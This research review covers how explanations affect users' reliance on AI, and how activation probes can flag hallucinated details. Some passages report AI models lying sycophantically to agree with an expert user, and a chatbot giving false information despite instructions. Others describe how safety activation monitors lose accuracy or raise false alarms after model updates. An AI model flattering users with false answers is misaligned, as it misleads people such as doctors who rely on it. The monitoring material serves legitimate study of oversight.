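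Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to the explanations' value. They said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full working. Yet the argument came from a model that had played no part in reaching the answer. When participants found the full working helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right in 55.8% of their judgements, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they didn't. Confusion about the working was apparently a useful warning that a more polished explanation might have removed. A developer who chose the explanation users preferred would have picked the one-sided argument, which led people to accept the most wrong answers.

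### Less trust, same behaviour

Users can also become more sceptical without acting on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a language model's answer into separate claims and matches each with evidence in the scientific papers the answer is meant to describe. The interface marks claims for which it finds no support and lists claims in the papers that the answer left out.

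Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA tested PaperTrail. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers about missions to Mars and one defending a paper against criticism. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other. The simpler interface also linked the model's answers to passages in the papers, so the experiment measured the benefit of more detailed sourcing rather than of having any sources at all.

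Average trust in the model was 4.22 out of 7 with the simpler interface and 3.68 with PaperTrail, a statistically significant drop. The team measured reliance by how much of the draft people left alone:

reliance = 1 − D / max(n_draft, n_final),

where D is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the draft into the final text, and n is the number of words in each. (The team ignored common words such as "the" and changes such as "optimise" to "optimised".) If someone replaces 50 words of a 200-word draft, their score is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75. The average was 0.73 with the simpler interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail, and the difference was not significant.

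The team calls this a gap between trust and behaviour. They suggest that learning a new interface took up people's attention and that editing is tiring, particularly with a target of about 20 minutes per draft. Participants also rated PaperTrail as harder to use. The team had already excluded 12 people, including some who rushed through the tasks without using the system, so the gap isn't simply due to people who ignored the information.

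The number of edited words is a crude measure of reliance. A participant who used PaperTrail to find and correct the only two false figures in a 200-word draft would score 0.99, almost the same score as someone who accepted the draft without reading it. A participant who rewrote every sentence for style but kept both errors would score close to 0. The scores therefore don't show whether people accepted fewer false claims, which was the aim of the interface. With 26 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in behaviour.

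The drop in trust is equally hard to judge. It would be an improvement if people had trusted the model too much before, but the trust scale has no point that corresponds to the model's actual accuracy. The team could have tested for overtrust by planting known errors in the drafts and counting how many remained uncorrected with each interface.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) argues that an explanation helps someone make a better decision only if it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations don't. For example, a heatmap can show that a model used a bird's beak to identify the species, but someone who doesn't know what that species' beak looks like still can't tell whether the answer is right.

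Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested a closely related idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Participants had to say which exit a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI. Solving a large maze takes a lot of effort, but if the AI draws its path, a person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. Across five studies with 731 participants, the team varied the difficulty of the maze, the effort needed to use the explanation, and the payment for a correct answer. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made checking easy. Explanations made less difference in easier mazes, where people could find the exit with little effort.

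The team describes the user's choice as a weighing of costs and benefits. In a simple version, a user will check an answer if

p·L > c,

where p is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. An explanation that lowers c should lead to more checking. But an explanation can also lower p by sounding convincing, and then people will check less. If a user thinks an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost an hour of work, checking is worthwhile if it takes less than 12 minutes. If a fluent explanation lowers the estimate to 5%, it is worthwhile only if it takes less than three minutes.

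This account fits several of the results. Highlighted words in a review do little to make checking easier, because the reader still has to judge the whole review. A link to a source makes checking much easier when the question is factual. PaperTrail made unsupported claims easier to find, but users still had to learn the interface, read the evidence and rewrite the text. The account also suggests that explanations will often disappoint where people need them most, because many medical and legal judgements have no known quick check that an explanation could provide.

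An interface can do part of the checking for the user. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers to the same question, one based on relevant documents and the other deliberately weaker. Participants said which they trusted more, then chose again after seeing truthful notes about both. A note might list the passages that supported an answer, link each statement to its source, or warn that the answer covered only one aspect of the topic. Answers that the model had written without documents carried a note that no source could be traced.

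Participants preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. This large shift was in the right direction because the notes differed according to the quality of the answer. But the notes made it almost explicit which answer to choose, and people still didn't prefer the better one in 135 comparisons. Some liked the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others dismissed sources as irrelevant to questions of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best.

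The sample was also small, with 21 participants, six of whom supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The experiment measured which answer people said they trusted more, not whether they acted on it. The researchers had built the weaknesses into the answers, whereas a system outside the laboratory would have to identify what an answer lacked.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another approach is to keep the explanation the same and change when people see the AI's suggestion. If users commit to an answer first, they have to think about the case, and a disagreement with the AI may make them look again. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found support for this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which tested several ways of slowing people down, including asking them to decide first. According to Spillner and colleagues, this reduced overreliance more than an ordinary explanation did. They also cite an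 experiment in which veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often.

Their own experiment found the opposite. Its 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and predicted whether 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was wrong about four students. Half the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and half made their own prediction first. About half of each group also saw an explanation.

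People who decided first accepted significantly more of the wrong predictions. Their odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high (estimated coefficient 0.46 on the log-odds scale), so someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong predictions would accept about 61% of them. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance with either procedure.

Spillner and colleagues found that people who had already made an effort were more open to the AI's suggestion. The researchers were surprised, since such people might be expected to defend their own choice. The group that decided first was 67% accurate before seeing the suggestions. Final accuracy across the whole experiment was 73%, the same as the AI's, so the procedure didn't produce a team better than the AI alone.

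One experiment doesn't settle the question. Every participant saw the same four wrong predictions, and the effect might differ with other cases. Participants were also paid a fixed amount, so mistakes didn't reduce their pay. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that making people decide first will protect them.

The procedure also changed the effect of explanations on trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who decided before seeing the prediction reported an average trust of 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without them. People who saw the prediction immediately reported 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without them. A developer who tests an explanation with one procedure and releases it with another could therefore get a different result.

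Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had all participants decide first, then varied what the AI showed them according to their current trust in it. Participants answered 30 questions with a simulated AI. After each question, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The doctors in one group chose a diagnosis based on a list of symptoms.

The doctors' trust was closely related to their mistakes. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's and the AI was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

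The researchers therefore showed an explanation in favour of the AI's answer when trust was low and one against it when trust was high. This reduced the two kinds of mistake by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%. These are the best results from several settings, with 20 to 30 people in each group. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also reduced overreliance, but forcing them to pause when trust was low didn't help them accept more of the AI's right answers.

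This result suggests why explanations have so little effect on average. An argument for the AI's answer may help a user who is too sceptical and harm one who is too trusting, so an experiment that shows it to both may find almost no difference. Adapting explanations to each user's trust would be difficult in a product, however, because few people would rate their trust after every question, and Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't estimate it accurately enough from users' behaviour. Outside experiments, people also rarely learn straight away whether an answer was right, so their trust may not change in the same way.

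### Where the explanations came from

Almost none of the explanations in these experiments came from an analysis of a model's internal mechanisms. The explanations in Haag's analysis were feature scores, examples and counterfactuals. Of the 90 studies that Atf and Lewis combined, 30 used methods such as LIME and SHAP, and 25 used models that people can read directly. PaperTrail compared the model's text with documents. Palod and colleagues used the model's own written reasoning and arguments from another model. The apartment study came closest of the experiments described here to showing people a model's actual computation, but its linear model could be understood without interpretability research.

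Some of the explanations were unlikely to reveal an error. Spillner and colleagues used rules that picked the three facts about a student that best fitted the AI's prediction, even when the prediction was wrong. The one-sided arguments about exam problems had the same flaw, because the prompt required a defence of every answer. Experiments with such explanations are good tests of how easily people are persuaded, and many real products offer explanations of this kind. But the experiments provide little evidence about what would happen if an explanation changed when the model was likely to be wrong.

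Internal analysis could in principle help users tell right answers from wrong ones, since a probe for false claims gives different readings for different answers. But a faithful circuit diagram would probably be a poor explanation for most users. It makes answers easier to check only for specialists, and an impressive diagram could easily make other people less inclined to check at all. A short warning based on internal readings might be more useful than a full account of the computation, if the warning appears mainly when the answer is wrong.

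## Warning users with readings of the model's internal state

A developer could use the model's activations to estimate which parts of an answer are likely to be wrong, and mark those parts instead of explaining the answer. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's notes might see a highlighted drug dose and look it up. The doctor wouldn't need to understand the model, but the warnings would have to appear much more often on errors than on correct statements.

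### Scoring each token

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect hallucinations in long answers. The probes score details such as names, dates and citations rather than whole claims, because a detail occupies particular tokens and a probe can score it as soon as the model writes it.

To make training data, the team had five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters answer thousands of questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the details in their answers, searched the web for each one and labelled it. The team counted a detail as hallucinated if Claude found it wrong or couldn't verify it.

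These labels contain many mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the team planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them but also rejected 15.8% of the unaltered details it checked. If those rates held for real answers in which 20% of the details are wrong, about 44% of the details labelled as hallucinated would be true. The probes may therefore learn partly to recognise details that are hard to confirm online.

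The simpler kind is a linear probe. It takes the activation at each token i in a layer near the end of the model and gives a probability p_i that the token belongs to a hallucinated detail. A detail's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

In a phrase such as "born in 2002", the last digits may be the only mistake, so training every token in the phrase to score high would be misleading. The team therefore minimised

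(1 − ω) Σ c_i · loss(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ loss(y_s, max p_i).

The left-hand sum covers every token, and the right-hand sum covers only the highest-scoring token in each detail s. The label y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The loss is −log p for a hallucination and −log(1 − p) otherwise. The weight c_i is 10 for tokens inside a detail and 1 for other tokens. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from all tokens at first and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each detail.

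The other kind adds LoRA to the earlier layers and trains it together with the linear probe. This makes hallucinations easier to detect but can also change what the model writes. To limit the change, the team can penalise differences between the adapted model's next-token probabilities and the original's. Another language model compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama adapted with this penalty to the original and preferred the adapted model's answers 52.8% of the time, so quality hardly changed.

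A LoRA probe resembles an ordinary fine-tuned classifier, because training changes the activations it reads. A linear probe is better evidence of what the original model already represents.

### Accuracy against simpler signals

Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with three measures of the model's uncertainty:

- Perplexity is 1 divided by the probability the model gave to the token it wrote.
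- Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.
- Semantic entropy measures disagreement between repeated samples. The model writes the passage ten times, another model groups the versions by meaning, and the score is −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the share of versions in group c. If all ten mean the same, the score is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is about 0.69.

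The table gives the AUC for Llama-3.3-70B, which here is the chance that a hallucinated detail scores higher than a correct one. Guessing would give 0.5. For maths, the comparison is between whole solutions rather than single details.

| Signal | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
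| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage is largest on long answers. On trivia, plain entropy beat the linear probe for the smaller Llama (0.94 against 0.92), so a developer whose product gives short factual answers may not need a probe.

The comparison on long answers gives the probes some advantage, because they were trained on labels made in the same way as the test labels, while the uncertainty measures had no training. The maths results are a useful check because their labels came from known answers. On maths, the linear probe still led on the larger Llama, but on the smaller one it scored 0.845 and semantic entropy scored 0.852.

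Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports a much bigger advantage. On four benchmarks, linear probes had AUCs of 0.904 to 1.000, and no method based on repeated samples exceeded 0.541. But each probe was tested on held-out examples from the benchmark it was trained on, which is an easier test than new material would be. The sampling methods also did so much worse than in Obeso's trivia test that the benchmarks may not have suited them.

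More elaborate probes don't reliably help. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) claims a large improvement from replacing linear probes with small neural networks, but Aiersilan found that such networks rarely gained more than 0.01.

SAE features don't reliably help either. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes trained on SAE features with ordinary probes under difficult conditions, including scarce data, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. The SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve results. This agrees with the SparseRM experiment, in which raw activations predicted preferences about as well as selected SAE directions.

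### Asking the model or using another one

The easiest way to get a warning is to ask the model whether it made something up. Obeso and colleagues quoted sentences from the model's answers back to it and asked whether each contained a hallucination. This worked fairly well for trivia, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.89, but poorly for long answers, at 0.58 to 0.68.

They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA to answer this question, but performance improved only slightly. This result partly addresses a gap in the *Features as Rewards* experiment, which compared trained probes with a model that had only a prompt. The small improvement is puzzling because a LoRA probe is itself a fine-tuned model. The team accepts that a different prompt or training set might have worked better.

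A probe can check an answer by reading a model other than the one that wrote it. Obeso and colleagues ran answers from each of their five models through the other four, and the AUCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a LoRA probe checked its own model's answers. Larger models were better at checking answers, and their answers were harder to check.

A hospital that uses a commercial model without access to its activations could still check the finished summaries by running them through an open model with a probe. But the probes seem to rely largely on what any capable model can notice in the text, which weakens the idea that they detect a model's private knowledge that it is making something up.

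*Grounding Probes* (2026) also detects hallucinations with a probe that reads a second model's activations. The probe had an F1 score of 0.763, compared with 0.792 for a rival detector. F1 combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of warnings that are correct. For two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers, the probe's F1 fell to about 0.40.

### Correct and false warnings

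A drop like this is partly a matter of arithmetic. When errors are rare, even a small rate of false alarms produces many false warnings. If a share e of details is wrong, and a probe flags a share R of the wrong details and a share F of the correct ones, the share of warnings that are correct is

eR / (eR + (1 − e)F).

Obeso and colleagues report R at the threshold where F is 10%. On long factual answers from the larger Llama, R was 39% for semantic entropy, 65% for the linear probe and 72% for the LoRA probe. The table applies these rates to 100 details and assumes the labels are correct. An error rate of 20% is close to the 23% of claims that were false in Gemma's long answers in *Features as Rewards*.

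| Wrong details per 100 | Signal | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct | Errors with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Semantic entropy | 7.8 | 8.0 | 49% | 12.2 |
| 20 | Linear probe | 12.9 | 8.0 | 62% | 7.1 |
| 20 | LoRA probe | 14.5 | 8.0 | 64% | 5.5 |
| 5 | Semantic entropy | 2.0 | 9.5 | 17% | 3.0 |
| 5 | Linear probe | 3.2 | 9.5 | 25% | 1.8 |
| 5 | LoRA probe | 3.6 | 9.5 | 28% | 1.4 |

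With 20 errors, the LoRA probe would help users decide which details to check. A flagged detail has a 64% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one has a 7% chance. If a mistake would waste an hour of work, a flagged detail is worth checking if that takes less than about 39 minutes, and an unflagged one only if it takes less than about four minutes. Without warnings, the limit would be 12 minutes for every detail.

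When the model makes five errors, nearly three quarters of the LoRA probe's warnings are false. People might soon ignore them. So the same probe could become less useful as the model improves, unless the developer raises the threshold and accepts more missed errors.

Developers could instead have the model refuse to answer when the probe's score is high, but this loses many correct answers. Obeso and colleagues say that a meaningful reduction in hallucinations currently means losing about half of them. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, find a similar loss in a simulation. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers when the confidence signal had an AUC of 0.71, and about 28% when the AUC was 0.85.

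The confidence scores in their simulation are well calibrated. But as Yona and colleagues point out, confidence that is accurate on average may not help anyone find the errors. The doctor who expected 80% accuracy for both routine cases and rare diseases had the same problem.

They also say that the drawback becomes negligible only at an AUC of 0.95 or more, far above what any reported method achieves on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Obeso's LoRA probe did reach 0.98 on trivia, but the team had kept only questions that the model got right or wrong in all five attempts, which probably made the test easier.

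### New subjects and flattery

A developer can rarely label examples from every subject users will ask about. Obeso's probes did well on medical questions from a benchmark they hadn't trained on, and on maths, where there were no names or dates to flag. But on long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, so labels for short questions are easier to collect but can't fully replace labels for long answers.

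Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a more serious failure. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of true and false statements, such as facts about the world, logical inferences and events in fiction. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others.

The team then asked the model science and maths exam questions, first with no information about the user and then with a biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. When the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert, the team counted this as a sycophantic lie. The probes barely detected these lies, with an AUC of about 0.55.

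A similar situation could easily arise in a hospital. If a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis and the model agrees sycophantically, a probe trained on ordinary facts might give no warning. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together, including sycophantic answers, worked well. The activations therefore contained the information, but the developer needed examples of the problem to find it.

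Fine-tuning seems to make this failure worse. On the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74. On the chat versions, the AUCs were 0.62 and 0.59.

### After the model changes

A developer who fine-tunes a model again may leave an old probe in place. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes were designed to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and cases where the model should refuse. None targeted hallucinations, so the results are only a guide to what a developer might expect.

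Duan trained the probes on the original models and tested them, unchanged, on updated ones. The AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after LoRA fine-tuning and in 54% after QLoRA, which fine-tunes a compressed model. Compression alone caused such a drop in only about 2% of cases.

This result is compatible with the earlier, more encouraging finding that base-model probes often transfer to tuned models. The median drop after LoRA was only 0.037, so a typical probe still worked. But in about 14% of the fine-tuning cases, the AUC fell below 0.70, which Duan considered unusable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found drops of roughly 0.08 to 0.10 for ordinary probes after similar updates to a small Qwen model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a case in which probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further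 training.

It is hard to guess which probes will fail. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, perhaps partly because some of the fine-tuning changed how the models handled such information. Yet fine-tuning the models to refuse unsafe requests did little harm to the refusal probes.

In Duan's tests, the information usually survived the model update but moved to a different direction. New probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. A method that needs no new labels also worked. Duan ran the same texts through the old and updated models, fitted a matrix A that maps the new activations h′ back to the old ones, and applied the old probe to Ah′. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the lenient standard of recovering half of the lost AUC. The personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original level.

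A probe can start giving many more false warnings even if its AUC stays the same, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank. If an update adds 0.2 to every score, the ranking doesn't change, but many correct details may now score above the warning threshold.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found that probes that flag harmful prompts can raise more false alarms after the model is updated. They set each threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose to 15.12%, although none of the AUCs in their main comparison changed by more than 0.0058. The rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one.

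They could correct the rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold. For a hallucination probe, the equivalent would be a stored set of fact-checked statements. A developer should therefore check the number of false warnings, as well as the AUC, after every update.

### Showing people a chatbot's traits

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested what happens when ordinary users see readings from a chatbot's activations. The readings described the chatbot's personality, not errors in its answers.

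Researchers recruited 80 people online and asked each to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. The chatbot ran on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The researchers used persona vectors to read the model's activations at the end of the instructions and predict how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, flattery and a tendency to make things up.

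Participants first predicted their chatbot's traits and said how much they trusted it. Then 42 of them saw the readings as a circular chart, where a longer segment meant a stronger trait. The others saw only definitions of the traits. Everyone could chat with their bot for ten minutes and revise its instructions.

People's predictions differed significantly from the readings on 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty than the readings showed, and less flattery. But the team compared the predictions with the activations, not with the chatbots' later replies. Some readings were also doubtful. When the team wrote test instructions for different levels of a trait, the requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the readings for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for making things up.

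Participants didn't predict the traits again after seeing the chart, so the experiment can't show whether it improved their predictions. The chart made no significant difference to their ratings of how well they could predict unintended behaviour. It also didn't lead them to revise their instructions more often or create chatbots with different traits.

After the chat, average trust was 5.60 out of 7 among people who had seen the chart and 5.13 among the others (p = 0.042). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart significantly increased trust, but this evidence is weak. The chart group had reported slightly higher trust beforehand, though not significantly so, and the change in trust during the experiment didn't differ significantly between the groups.

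Even if the chart raised trust, it didn't make people feel better able to predict the chatbot. They still rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. The study had no third group that saw charts with random readings, so it is unclear whether the content mattered or people simply found a detailed chart reassuring. One participant did describe the kind of benefit the team had hoped for. The chart had indicated that the chatbot wasn't prioritising honesty, despite instructions to be truthful, and the chatbot then gave false information.

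### From the model's confidence to the user's

Users usually have to infer a model's confidence from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared the model's own confidence with people's confidence in its answers. People's confidence was less well calibrated than the model's and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers worded each explanation to match the model's confidence.

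Encouragingly, this suggests that people can use a model's uncertainty if the wording conveys it. The method didn't require a probe, and it measured what people believed, not whether they accepted or checked the answers.

Yona and colleagues similarly want models to express uncertainty in words that match their internal state. They define "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. They argue that this is achievable even if no one can build a perfect detector of errors. But a model that gives the same wrong drug dose every time would still sound confident. Yona and colleagues call such cases honest mistakes and say that only better knowledge can fix them. For a doctor, these may be the most dangerous errors, and a probe that caught even some of them would provide a warning that honest wording can't.

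A limited search found no experiment that gave people warnings from a hallucination probe and measured how many right and wrong answers they then accepted. Evidence on other warnings is mixed. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) cites evidence that warnings about false information can help people notice hallucinations. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a randomised trial that, according to its title, found that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. A notice shown with every answer can make people more careful, but they can't use it to decide which answers to check.

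In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people who saw web search results alongside a model's output were better at detecting hallucinations, but they rated the model lower. The lower ratings may be a sign that the search results helped people notice the model's errors, though a developer might treat the ratings as a reason to remove the results.

Even an accurate warning might not change what people do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which 77 people used a language model that had been given plausible false information. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs, and some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. People might also assume that text without a warning is correct, although in the example with 20 errors, the best probe missed more than five.

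A direct test would give people long answers with known errors and randomly assign each person to see no warnings, warnings from a probe, warnings based on entropy, or the same number of warnings in random places. Researchers would count how many correct and incorrect details each group accepted. The random warnings would show how much of any benefit came from making people more careful in general, and comparing the probe and entropy groups would show whether the probe was worth training.
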